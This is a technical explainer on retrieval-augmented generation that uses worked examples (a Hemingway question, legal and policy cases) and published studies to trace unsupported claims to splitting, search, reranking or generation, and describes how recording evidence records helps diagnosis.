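# Tracing unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation to the retrieval or the writing stage

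## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what a grounding error is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever selects short passages relevant to a question from a document collection. Papers often call these passages "chunks". A language model, the generator, then writes an answer from the question and the passages. RAG is mainly used to answer from material that the model never saw in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A grounding error is a claim in the answer that the retrieved passages do not support, whether or not the claim is true.

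### Origin and purpose

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Language models of the time already held a good deal of factual knowledge in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is called parametric knowledge or, more plainly, model memory. It is hard to revise and offers no source for a statement, and a model drawing on it sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. To address these problems, Lewis and colleagues gave the model a second, external memory. They split the text of Wikipedia as of December 2018 into 21 million passages of about 100 words and added a component to search them. People can read this memory and change it by editing the documents.

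Researchers hoped retrieval would reduce invented claims because a model that has the relevant sentence in its input can restate it instead of reconstructing the fact from its training. Early results supported this. Lewis and colleagues asked their system to name the holders of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%, so the answers depended on the documents. A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied the method to chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* and reduced hallucinated responses by more than 60%.

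A generator can still draw on model memory when it has retrieved passages, however. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as a strength, since a system that only copies text from passages would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the answers may have built on clues in the passages; others presumably came from model memory. Lewis and colleagues also saw the system combine the two sources when it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage strongly influenced the first word of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and then its influence faded. Given only "The Sun", the generator could complete the title without any passage.

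### One question through the pipeline

A user might ask about the same author, "When did *A Farewell to Arms* come out, who published it, and what did Hemingway base it on?"

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. OpenAI's file-search tool makes passages of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400, so that a sentence cut at one boundary is likely to appear whole in the neighbouring passage. Where the documents are split can affect whether the system finds the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a platform that a holiday company had introduced. The sentence identifying it as an online booking platform fell just outside the passage, and the system replied that the platform was not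 specified. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) reports how often such losses occurred over 500 questions. Splitting the documents into 80-token passages, without overlap and with very short fragments removed, made 23 of the questions unanswerable before any search took place. With 140-token passages, 3 were unanswerable.

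The system then indexes the passages. A word-based index records which terms occur in which passage. A meaning-based index stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for passages of similar meaning. A search for the exact title *A Farewell to Arms* suits the word-based index, while a search for "Hemingway's novel of the Italian front" would need the meaning-based one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical system as keeping both.

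When the question arrives, the system may rewrite it into one or more search queries. OpenAI's tool breaks a complex question into several searches and runs them in parallel, which would suit this one with its three parts. In the meaning-based search of Lewis and colleagues, one neural network turns the question into a vector $\mathbf{e}_q$ and another turns each passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}_z$. The probability of choosing a passage grows with the inner product of the two:

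$$p(z \mid q) \propto \exp(\mathbf{d}_z \cdot \mathbf{e}_q)$$

The system passes the highest-scoring passages to the next stage. If it has also run a word-based search, it merges the two rankings, and developers can adjust the weight of each, as OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide explains.

A reranker then reorders the candidates. Tang and colleagues explain that the first search should miss as little relevant text as possible, while the reranker should put the best passages at the top. The generator receives only the passages above the cut-off.

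Software then assembles the prompt, the full text that the generator receives. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an instruction, a question and passages. Muthyam instructed the model to answer briefly from the passages alone and to write NOT_FOUND if they didn't contain the answer. The prompt has limited room for passages (about 452 tokens in Muthyam's experiment), so a retrieved passage may not fit.

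Finally the generator writes, one token at a time. Each token depends on the question, the passages and the tokens already written, and also on the weights $\theta$:

$$p(m \mid q, C) = \prod_i p_\theta(m_i \mid q, C, m_{1:i-1})$$

This formula does not confine the answer to the passages. The passages shift the probabilities, often strongly, but so does whatever the model learned in training, which is stored in $\theta$. The instruction to use only the context is also text in the prompt, so it too only shifts the probabilities.

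Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, a framework for diagnosing RAG systems, condense the whole process into two lines, which in slightly adapted form read:

$$C = R(q, D, k)$$
$$m = G(q, C)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the document collection, and $k$ is the number of passages to return. $R$ is the retriever, which for convenience includes splitting and reranking. $C$ is the set of passages in the prompt, $G$ is the generator, and $m$ is its answer. The second line leaves out the instruction and the weights, so two generators with the same $q$ and $C$ can write different answers.

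### Supported, true, both or neither

Suppose $k = 3$ and the search returns the passages below. They are adapted from two that Lewis and colleagues printed, with a wrong date added on purpose.

- P1: Hemingway drew on his service in the First World War for *A Farewell to Arms*.
- P2: *A Farewell to Arms* appeared in 1928.
- P3: Hemingway's debut novel, *The Sun Also Rises*, appeared in 1926.

The generator answers: "Hemingway based *A Farewell to Arms* on his service in the First World War. The novel appeared in 1928. Charles Scribner's Sons published it. It was his first novel."

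A claim is a single factual statement, extracted from an answer so that somebody can check it on its own. This answer has four.

| Claim | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hemingway based the novel on his war service | Yes (P1) | Yes |
| 2. It appeared in 1928 | Yes (P2) | No, it appeared in 1929 |
| 3. Charles Scribner's Sons published it | No, they name no publisher | Yes |
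| 4. It was his first novel | No, P3 names a different debut | No |

A claim counts as supported if it follows from the passages that the generator received. It can paraphrase the passages or be inferred from them. For example, "*A Farewell to Arms* came out after *The Sun Also Rises*" follows from P2 and P3 together, though neither states it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) classifies such claims as implicitly supported. The passages must support the whole claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a service that scores answers against reference texts, counts a claim as grounded only if the texts entail all of it. "The novel appeared in 1928 in New York" would fail because P2 gives no place.

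Claims 3 and 4 are different kinds of grounding error. The evaluation of *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, separates contradictions, such as a dose that differs from the source's, from unsupported additions, which introduce something the source does not contain. Claim 3 is a true but unsupported addition, and claim 4 contradicts P3.

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the passages support:

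$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims in } m \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } m}$$

For the Hemingway answer it is 2/4. Correctness is agreement with the facts or, in most experiments, with a reference answer prepared beforehand. Counted claim by claim, correctness is also 2/4 here, but only claim 1 scores on both measures. The mistake in claim 2 comes from the document, which the generator reproduced faithfully, so no check against the passages can catch it.

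People could disagree about whether claim 3 is an error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in machine-written news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They classed this as a hallucination but accepted such additions if they were true and improved the summary. In their data, however, over 90% of the material that summarizers added from outside the article was wrong. That figure is for 2020 models and may not hold for current ones.

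For question answering, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) argues for the stricter rule. In its example, a model asked where the band One Direction is from answered London, which matched the reference answer, and added Mullingar, which is correct but not supported by the passage. The paper argues that confining answers to the documents lets users see what an answer is based on and lets the system's owners update answers by updating the documents. The stricter rule seems right for RAG, because a person reading the Hemingway answer beside its three passages cannot tell that claim 3 is true, and the sentence would have looked just as plausible if the generator had named the wrong publisher.

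Studies use different terms for unsupported claims, which makes the studies harder to compare. Maynez and colleagues would call claim 3 a hallucination. Ru and colleagues use that word only for unsupported claims that are also incorrect, and would classify claim 3 as "self-knowledge". Under the definitions in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, claim 3 would not count as "fabricated", because outside knowledge supports it. The term "grounding error" applies to claim 3 whichever of these definitions is used.

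Abstention is declining to answer because the retrieved passages do not contain enough evidence for a definite answer. The Hemingway system should have abstained on the publisher. Itai and colleagues also expect abstention when splitting a document has left only a fragment of the relevant text. When passages contradict one another, they accept either abstention or an explicit warning about the conflict.

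Researchers disagree about how to score abstention. The *MAM-AI* evaluation does not treat a refusal as unfaithful, since a refusal contains no invented claims. The 2023 question-answering study counts the ability to abstain when the passages are irrelevant as part of faithfulness. The ratio above is undefined for a bare refusal, because a refusal with no claims makes the denominator zero. A refusal can still be incorrect. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, gives an example of a "faithful but incorrect" response, which reports missing evidence when the question was answerable.

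### Two meanings of separation

Separating retrieval from synthesis (writing the answer) can mean a way of building a system or a way of testing one.

As a way of building, it means that the retriever finishes and hands over $C$, a definite list of passages that anyone can read and store, before the generator writes a word. Placing passages in the prompt produces this hand-over almost for free, and Tang and colleagues describe it as the default today. The original system was less tidy. Lewis and colleagues trained the query side of the retriever jointly with the generator, and in one version computed the probability of an answer as a weighted sum over the top $k$ passages, each of which the generator had read separately:

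$$p(m \mid q) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid q)\, p(m \mid q, z)$$

In another version, each token of the answer could draw on a different passage. An observer could see which passages influenced the answer, but the generator never received one fixed set of evidence. Systems in which the model decides when to search again make retrieval and writing hard to separate in a different way, because they pass evidence to the generator many times.

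Testing the retriever and the generator separately means checking whether the retriever obtained the evidence and whether the generator's answer is correct and supported. Tang and colleagues point out that a score for the final answer alone does not distinguish evidence that the system retrieved but ignored from evidence that it never retrieved.

A retriever and a generator can be evaluated separately even if they were trained together. Lewis and colleagues trained the two jointly but also tested the retriever by itself on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with annotated evidence. The top-ranked document came from an article annotated as evidence in 71% of cases, and the top ten included such a document in 90%. A system that keeps retrieval and generation as distinct steps may still be scored only on its final answers.

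Testing the generator alone requires a controlled setup. The *MAM-AI* evaluation replaced live search with oracle evidence, which consists of passages already known to be relevant. Every generator received the same passages, so differences between generators could not come from retrieval. Itai and colleagues wrote their questions about fictional companies, products and people, so models could not answer from memory.

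In the Hemingway example, someone testing the retriever would check the three passages for a date, a publisher and a source of inspiration, and find that the date is wrong and the publisher is missing. To test the generator, they would take the passages as given, including the wrong date, and mark claims 3 and 4 as unsupported.

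## Why an unsupported claim does not reveal its cause

Someone who finds an unsupported claim then has to work out which part of the system to repair. The wording of the claim seldom helps, because different faults can produce the same sentence.

### Different faults, one sentence

Suppose the Hemingway system had answered that *A Farewell to Arms* appeared in 1926, which is the year of *The Sun Also Rises*. Any of the following could have happened:

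- The search never found a passage that dates the novel, and the generator used the only year in its prompt.
- Splitting had separated the date from the novel's title, or the reranker had dropped the passage with the date, so the prompt again contained only 1926.
- The passage with the date reached the generator, which mixed up the two novels.
- The passage with the date reached the generator, which wrote a different date from model memory.

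A better search could have helped only if the passage was missing from the prompt, and the answer gives no hint whether it was.

In three published examples, the user reads that some information is missing, but the fault lies in a different stage each time. The holiday company's platform was "not specified" because splitting had cut off the sentence that described it. Leung and colleagues also report a question about which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer prison sentence. The system named Torres, with four years, and added that the context did not mention Price's sentence. Price had received eight years. The search had found the passage with this information, but the reranker had placed it below the cut-off. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, describe a company chatbot that tells an employee the documents contain nothing on how many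 days of parental leave new staff receive. The relevant part of the leave policy was in the prompt, but the generator did not use it.

A correct claim can also hide a fault. In another example from Naveed and colleagues, the chatbot correctly explains what GDPR stands for, even though the retriever missed the section that defines the term. The generator answered from model memory. Nobody is likely to complain about this grounding error, but the same retrieval fault will do damage when an employee asks about the company's own procedures, which the model cannot have learned in training.

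Xia (2026) argues in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that scores for the final answer do not reveal the cause either. Muthyam therefore sorts wrong answers by whether the search failed, the evidence was lost while software assembled the prompt, or the generator had the evidence and still failed. Telling these cases apart requires records from inside the pipeline.

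### Two senses of "cause"

Asking what caused a claim can mean asking which component wrote it, or asking what change would have prevented it.

The generator writes every claim in the answer, including the unsupported ones, and it could have avoided those by abstaining. This is true however good or bad the search was, so it does not help a developer decide where to spend effort. Developers usually want to know whether a better search would have prevented the claim.

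That question concerns a run that never took place. In the notation used earlier, the generator produced $m = G(q, C)$ from the passages $C$. Let $C^*$ be the passages that a better retriever would have delivered. The search caused the error, in the preventive sense, if

$$G(q, C) \text{ contains the error and } G(q, C^*) \text{ does not.}$$

A log of the original run contains $C$ and $m$ but not $G(q, C^*)$. We can only guess at that output unless we run the generator again with the other passages, as experiments with oracle evidence do. Generators usually pick their words partly at random, so one rerun may differ from the original by chance, and a fair comparison needs several.

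Research on longer chains of steps has defined this kind of cause formally. *CORRECT* (2025), which studies systems of several cooperating agents, calls a step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would turn failure into success. In *HPFA* (2026), which studies reasoning by language models, the rerun keeps everything before the step, replaces the step, and regenerates everything after it.

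More than one stage can pass such a test. The Hemingway system claimed, without support, that Charles Scribner's Sons published the novel. Adding a passage that names the publisher would support the claim. Keeping the same three passages but using a generator that abstains would remove it. Either repair would have prevented the grounding error, so the question of which stage was the real cause has no single answer here.

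A fault in the search does not always lead to a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues injected faults into running pipelines, one stage at a time, on questions the same pipelines had handled without any fault. Judge models then labelled each stage of each run. In 50 runs the judges confirmed that the retriever had failed to return the evidence, and 49 of those runs ended in a wrong answer. In another 74 runs the pipeline searched with a misspelled name, and only 3 answers were wrong.

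The judges found a fault in a later stage in only 8 of the 50 runs without evidence. They counted a generator as faulty whenever it made an unsupported claim, so by their judgment at most 8 of these answers contained one. Most of the others were presumably wrong because the system declined to answer an answerable question. Missing evidence therefore nearly always kept the user from getting the right answer, but it seldom led to an unsupported claim. The generators in these runs were GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and weaker models may well make unsupported claims more often.

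Without an intervention of this kind, it is easy to mistake co-occurrence for causation. In Naveed and colleagues' 1,500 ordinary runs, 357 answers were wrong, and 252 of these came from runs with at least one faulty stage before the generator. At one point the paper describes the 252 as "caused by" such a stage, but the labels show only that the fault and the wrong answer occurred in the same run. Of the 551 runs in the set with a faulty stage somewhere, 202 still ended in a correct answer.

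Better search does not always go with better answers. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) compared 12 combinations of retriever, reranker and generator on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry, using the officials' replies as reference answers. Better reranking was associated with better answers, but higher retrieval recall (the share of relevant statutes that the search found) was associated with worse ones. The study measured recall over the first 200 results but gave the generators only 20, which may explain part of this pattern. Kim and Lee aimed to find the origin of each hallucination, but their regression relates component scores to accuracy over many questions, so it cannot show whether a better search would have changed a particular answer.

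### Sorting unsupported sentences by hand

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to sort unsupported sentences by cause in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*. They had three models use sets of web documents to write paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The models were GPT-3.5, a small open model called Alpaca, and WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained to search the web and write from what it found. Annotators marked each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported.

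Chen and colleagues then examined 30 unsupported sentences from each combination of model and documents, or all 17 in WebGPT's case. They used three categories, which could overlap:

- *Retrieval failure*: the documents did not answer the question. One user asked why a film seems shorter on a second viewing, and the documents explained only why time flies when people are busy.
- *Hallucinated facts*: the sentence added something absent from the documents. An answer about the stock market told the reader to buy shares from a broker, which the documents never mentioned.
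- *Incorrect synthesis*: the sentence combined material from the documents wrongly. The documents stated that explosions produce larger P waves (a type of seismic wave) than S waves when compared with earthquakes, and the answer attributed the larger P waves to earthquakes.

They reported retrieval failure in 54% of the sentences, hallucinated facts in 72% and incorrect synthesis in 14%. About 14% turned out to be annotation errors, meaning that the sentence should not have counted as unsupported in the first place. The percentages appear to have different bases, since the 54% matches the paper's counts only if the annotation errors are left out. Adding up the counts for the four combinations gives a clearer picture:

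| | Relevant documents | Irrelevant documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts | 36 | 41 | 77 |
| Incorrect synthesis | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 42 | 50 | 92 |

The remaining 15 sentences were the annotation errors.

The counts in the two columns are similar. Generators added facts of their own 36 times when the documents were relevant, so retrieval failure cannot explain every unsupported claim. Still, irrelevant documents seem to raise the risk. The documents WebGPT gathered were sufficient for 85% of the questions in a sample of 20, yet when GPT-3.5 wrote from documents of this kind, 16 of its 25 genuine errors involved irrelevant ones. This is again only an association, since a hard question might make the search fail and also make the generator more likely to fill gaps.

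Another comparison in the same study held the documents fixed and changed the generator, which comes closer to a counterfactual. Given WebGPT's documents, 3% of WebGPT's sentences were unsupported, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's and 32% of Alpaca's. Many of Alpaca's errors were evidently avoidable without changing the search, although these models are several generations old and the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

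### Sixteen error types in four stages

Leung and colleagues divided the pipeline more finely. Their taxonomy groups 16 error types by the stage they consider responsible for each. In the table, "splitting" and "search" stand for what they call chunking and retrieval.

| Stage | Error types |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Overchunking (pieces too small); underchunking (pieces too large and mixed); context mismatch (a split separates text from what it refers to) |
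| Search | Missed retrieval; low relevance; semantic drift (passages match keywords but not the intent) |
| Reranking | Low recall (needed passages dropped); low precision (irrelevant passages ranked high) |
| Generation | Abstention failure; fabricated content; parametric overreliance (use of model memory instead of the passages); incomplete answer; misinterpretation; contextual misalignment (true, but not what the user asked); chronological inconsistency; numerical error |

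The taxonomy covers wrong answers, which are not the same as unsupported claims. Fabricated content is by definition a grounding error, but the passages may fully support an incomplete answer.

The Price and Torres case is an example of low recall in reranking. Leung and colleagues illustrate context mismatch with the question "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?" According to the document, "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form. Splitting the document had put this sentence in a passage without the word "Philippines", so the search gave the passage a low score. The system replied vaguely that the reasons were location, climate and topography.

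A misinterpretation happened when a user asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received. The system correctly said that Ward had received four years, but then said that Ruiz had 30 days to appeal, which did not answer the question. According to Leung and colleagues, the generator had wrongly treated facts about the two defendants as connected.

Even in the paper's own examples, the choice of stage can look arbitrary. Three of the questions had no answer in the documents, so the system should have abstained each time. Instead, it described a risk management system at a cleaning company, named the New York Stock Exchange as where a retailer's shares trade, and calculated a firm's liabilities as $85 million from figures that did not allow the calculation. Leung and colleagues assign the first answer to splitting, because the passages contained so much side material. They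 assign the second answer to reranking, because irrelevant passages about New York ranked high, and the third to generation. One could equally assign all three to the generator's failure to abstain.

### Working backwards from the answer

To apply the taxonomy at scale, Leung and colleagues built RAGEC, a program that assigns each wrong answer to a stage. They tested it mainly on DragonBall, a set of questions about artificially generated financial, legal and medical documents. GPT-4o first compares each answer with the reference answer. For the wrong ones, RAGEC has to establish which passages contain the evidence. It asks a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, ten times and keeps the passages that the model picks more than eight times. Call these reference passages $E$, the search results $S$, and the passages that reach the generator $C$. The program then works backwards through the pipeline:

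1. *Did enough evidence reach the generator?* If more than half of the reference passages did, that is, if $|E \cap C| / |E| > 1/2$, the error belongs to generation. It also belongs to generation if there are no reference passages, since the question is then probably unanswerable.
2. *Did the reranker lose evidence?* If any reference passage is in $S$ but not in $C$, the error belongs to reranking.
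3. *Do the reference passages contain the question's concepts?* GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and looks for each one in $E$. If it finds fewer than 80% of them, the error belongs to splitting.
4. If none of these tests has assigned the error, it belongs to search.

For the typhoon question, we assume that the passage about the Pacific is the only reference passage and that the question has two concepts, the Philippines and typhoons. The passage never reached the generator, so step 1 does not apply. The search had not found it either, so the reranker could not have dropped it. The passage contains only one of the two concepts, or 50%, so RAGEC assigns the error to splitting, which agrees with the human explanation.

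Step 1 is the weak point, because a generator can receive more than half of the reference passages and still not have enough to answer. Suppose the Price and Torres question had three reference passages, two about Torres and one about Price, and the reranker dropped the one about Price. Two thirds of the evidence would have reached the generator, so RAGEC would assign the error to generation, although no generator could have made the comparison from those passages. Similarly, the rule about unanswerable questions would assign the cleaning company and stock exchange cases to generation, contrary to the taxonomy's own examples.

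### Agreement with human labels

On the English part of DragonBall, RAGEC classified 832 of 3,108 answers as wrong. Leung and colleagues themselves labelled 406 DragonBall answers that had been judged wrong, choosing the earliest stage that had gone wrong and one or more error types within that stage. They confirmed 377 (92.9%) as errors. RAGEC's stage matched theirs in 57.8% of the confirmed cases, and its error type matched in 40.3%.

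The rows below show the human label and the columns show RAGEC's.

| Human label | Splitting | Search | Reranking | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Search | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

RAGEC assigned 122 errors to the generator, while the human annotators assigned 93, and they agreed on only 62. When RAGEC labels an error "generation", an expert would therefore agree about half the time. In the largest group of disagreements, 40 answers, the annotators attributed the error to search and RAGEC attributed it to generation. Some of these disagreements probably arise because the annotators work from the beginning of the process and RAGEC works from the end. If the search finds two of three needed passages, an annotator stops at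 search, while RAGEC stops at generation.

Merging splitting, search and reranking into one retriever category raises RAGEC's agreement with the annotators to 286 of 377 cases, or 76%. But agreement can be high just because one category dominates, and a program that always answered "retriever" would agree in 284 cases. RAGEC is still more useful than that program, because it identifies two thirds of the errors that the annotators attributed to the generator.

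Leung and colleagues also tried simpler designs, which did worse. Giving a model all the information at once and asking for an error type produced 41.1% agreement on the stage. Checking the stages in order, starting with splitting, and stopping at the first that looked faulty produced 47.5% agreement and failed to identify splitting errors correctly. A badly placed split is hard to recognize as the cause of an error without knowing what happened to the passage later.

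People may also disagree about causes. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) measured this for failures of reasoning, not for RAG, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Native speakers and a reference rater agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were right (kappa 0.93), but only slightly more than chance on whether a wrong answer showed one particular type of failure (kappa 0.09). Either the category is ambiguous or the reference rater applied it unusually, and the study could not determine which. The same calculation on RAGEC's stage labels gives a kappa of 0.41, which is well above chance but too low to trust the label for any one answer.

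### A repair guided by imperfect labels

Labels that are poor for single answers can still be useful in aggregate. Leung and colleagues used RAGEC's breakdown of the 832 errors to decide how to change their system. Most splitting errors were context mismatches, so they split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length. Missed evidence was the most common search and reranking error, so they retrieved more passages and gave more of them to the generator. They did not change the generator itself. The number of errors fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%.

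| RAGEC's label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

This amounts to a counterfactual test on the whole set of questions. With the same generator and different passages, 298 fewer answers were wrong. Apart from chance variation, changes to retrieval could therefore prevent at least 298 of the original errors, however those errors were labeled. Leung and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment does not show which one reduced the errors. It is also hard to say how much the labels contributed, because many developers would have tried giving the generator more passages without any diagnosis.

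Fabricated content rose from 34 cases to 53 even as the total fell. Some of these may be old generator faults that appeared only once the evidence reached the generator and RAGEC no longer stopped at an earlier stage. Or the longer prompts may have made generation harder, as Muthyam suspects happens when a system retrieves more evidence. Deciding between these explanations would require following each question through both versions of the system.

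### The earliest faulty stage as a convention

When several stages fail in one run, someone who wants a single label needs a rule for choosing it. Leung and colleagues' annotators took the earliest faulty stage, because errors travel down the pipeline. The rule has practical merits. The counts add up to the number of wrong answers, and developers start where a repair may also remove trouble further along. *HPFA* uses a stricter version, in which the root cause is step

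$$k = \min\{\, j : \text{some replacement for step } j \text{ leads to a correct outcome} \,\}$$

and any later steps that could also have been repaired count as its consequences.

For RAG, "consequences" is too strong, because a missing passage does not make an unsupported claim inevitable. In the Price and Torres case, the reranker dropped Price's sentence. The generator correctly wrote that this information was missing, but it also wrote that Torres's sentence was longer, which nothing in its passages supported. Leung and colleagues classify the case under reranking, so the unsupported comparison is not counted as a generator error.

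Naveed and colleagues labelled every faulty stage, so their data can be used to estimate how much a single label discards. Their 551 faulty runs contained 670 faults, so one label per run would have dropped 119 of them, or 18%. Under the earliest-stage rule, the dropped faults are always in later stages. The rule undercounts generator faults because the generator comes last and receives a label only when the judges find nothing wrong before it. RAGEC's backward search favours later stages instead. Two studies can therefore report very different shares of "generator errors" for the same system because one searched forward from the first stage and the other backward from the last.

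The earliest fault may also be harmless. If a pipeline searches with a misspelled name, finds the right passage anyway, and the generator then misreads it, the earliest-stage label goes to the misspelling, even though correcting it would not change the answer. *HPFA*'s rule avoids this by testing whether a correction can rescue the outcome, but this requires rerunning the steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work through many steps, instead labels both the origin, which is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. According to the study, the two may not always coincide.

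The earliest-stage label is a reasonable guide to what to repair first, but a poor basis for estimating how often a generator makes claims its passages do not support. That estimate requires comparing each answer with the passages the generator received, whether or not retrieval succeeded. By this method, the answer about Price and Torres counts as a failure of both the reranker and the generator.

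## Fixing and recording the evidence before the answer is written

Comparing an answer with the passages the generator received requires a copy of those passages. The time to make one is the hand-over, after the software has assembled the prompt and before the generator produces a token. A developer who saves the pipeline's state at this point can later inspect the evidence, replay it (give the generator the same prompt again), or replace some of it to see whether the answer changes. The saved state and the answer together form the evidence record.

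### What an evidence record holds

The record needs an entry for every point at which the pipeline can lose or alter evidence.

| Item | Question it lets an investigator answer |
|---|---|
| The user's question and every search query made from it | Did the system search for the right thing? |
| The version of the document collection and the splitting settings | Did the evidence exist, and did splitting cut it up? |
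| The search results before reranking | Did the search find the evidence? |
| The results after reranking, with the cut-off | Did the reranker drop it? |
| The full prompt, with the passages in their order | Did the evidence reach the generator, where did it stand, and what instructions came with it? |
| The generator's version and settings, such as how randomly it picks words | Can somebody repeat the run? |
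| The answer, with any citations | Which claims need explaining? |

In the case of the defendants Price and Torres, the passage about Price would be in the list before reranking but not after. Someone who had saved only the final prompt could see that the passage was missing, but not whether the search had failed to find it or the reranker had removed it.

The order of the passages matters because generators do not use passages in all positions equally. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small open models cite their sources. On a set of biomedical questions, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two of the five documents in the prompt. A generator that doesn't use the fourth passage might use it if it came first, so a record of the passages that doesn't preserve their order may not reproduce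 the failure.

The instructions in the prompt also affect what a model cites. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models answered questions about research papers and cited the lines they relied on. Citation scores fell when the prompt also included each paper's abstract. About 44% of the citations pointed to titles or abstracts, which the reference annotations never count as evidence. Adding an instruction not to cite titles or abstracts, while leaving them visible, raised scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the exact prompts, an investigator could easily have blamed the retriever or the models for the lower scores.

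### Replaying and replacing evidence

Storing the retrieved evidence allows a fair comparison of generators. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the search once for 222 questions that a language model had written from four clinical guidelines. They gave the same stored sections to 14 models, which had to attach a verbatim quote to every clinical claim. The share of claims that the attached quotes fully supported ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, a difference that retrieval cannot explain because every model received the same sections.

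The stored sections also helped distinguish unsupported claims from badly cited ones. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. When a quote fell short, it had usually left out some detail of the claim. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searched the stored sections for the missing details and found support for another 316 claims, bringing the total to 85.1%. Only about 31 claims, or 5%, added something that the judge could not find in the sections. Most of the other shortfalls were overstated recommendations or claims without a valid quote. Someone with only the answers and quotes might have concluded that the model went beyond its evidence most of the time. The 85.1% figure depends on a single judge model.

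Replaying the generator requires only the prompt, the model and its settings. Testing a change to the search also requires rerunning the retriever. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a workbench for testing such changes. It groups failed cases by type and proposes a change of settings for each group. It can rerun the affected cases if the developer approves, and it logs the decision. On questions about fictional companies, switching on a reranker improved all 7 cases in which the search had returned too much irrelevant text. Raising the number of passages from 3 to 6 improved 5 of 8 cases in which part of the evidence was missing, left 2 unchanged and made 1 worse. There were few cases, and the same small model wrote and graded the answers, so these figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how well it works.

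A provider may also withdraw the model that wrote the original answer. Investigators can then run the stored prompt only on a different model, and the result is weak evidence of why the original model made its mistake.

### Retrieving, then writing with citations

In the simplest arrangement, the generator writes straight from the retrieved passages and adds citations as it goes if the prompt asks for them. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the model writes each claim before attaching the quote, so the quote does not limit what the claim can contain.

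A missing or wrong citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is unsupported. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sometimes ended its answers with a recap that cited nothing, although the passages may well have supported it. If the Hemingway system had cited P3 for the claim about his war service, P1 would still have supported the claim.

A reviewer can compare the claim with all the passages recorded in the prompt. If none of them supports the claim, the generator went beyond its evidence. Earlier entries in the record then show whether the search found suitable evidence that never reached the prompt. If the search found none, someone still has to check whether the document collection contained any.

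### Selecting spans before writing

A second arrangement adds a step between retrieval and writing. The system first picks out spans, which are short stretches of text within the passages, and then writes from those. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work as follows:

1. *Selection.* A model copies out the spans that bear on the question. Software looks for each one in the documents and discards any that it cannot find.
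2. *Planning.* The model sorts the spans into ordered groups $H_1, \dots, H_n$, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. *Writing.* The model writes one sentence at a time, each from its own group of spans and the sentences already written:

$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i}, H_{i+1})$$

The spans in $H_{i+1}$ then serve as the citation for sentence $s_{i+1}$.

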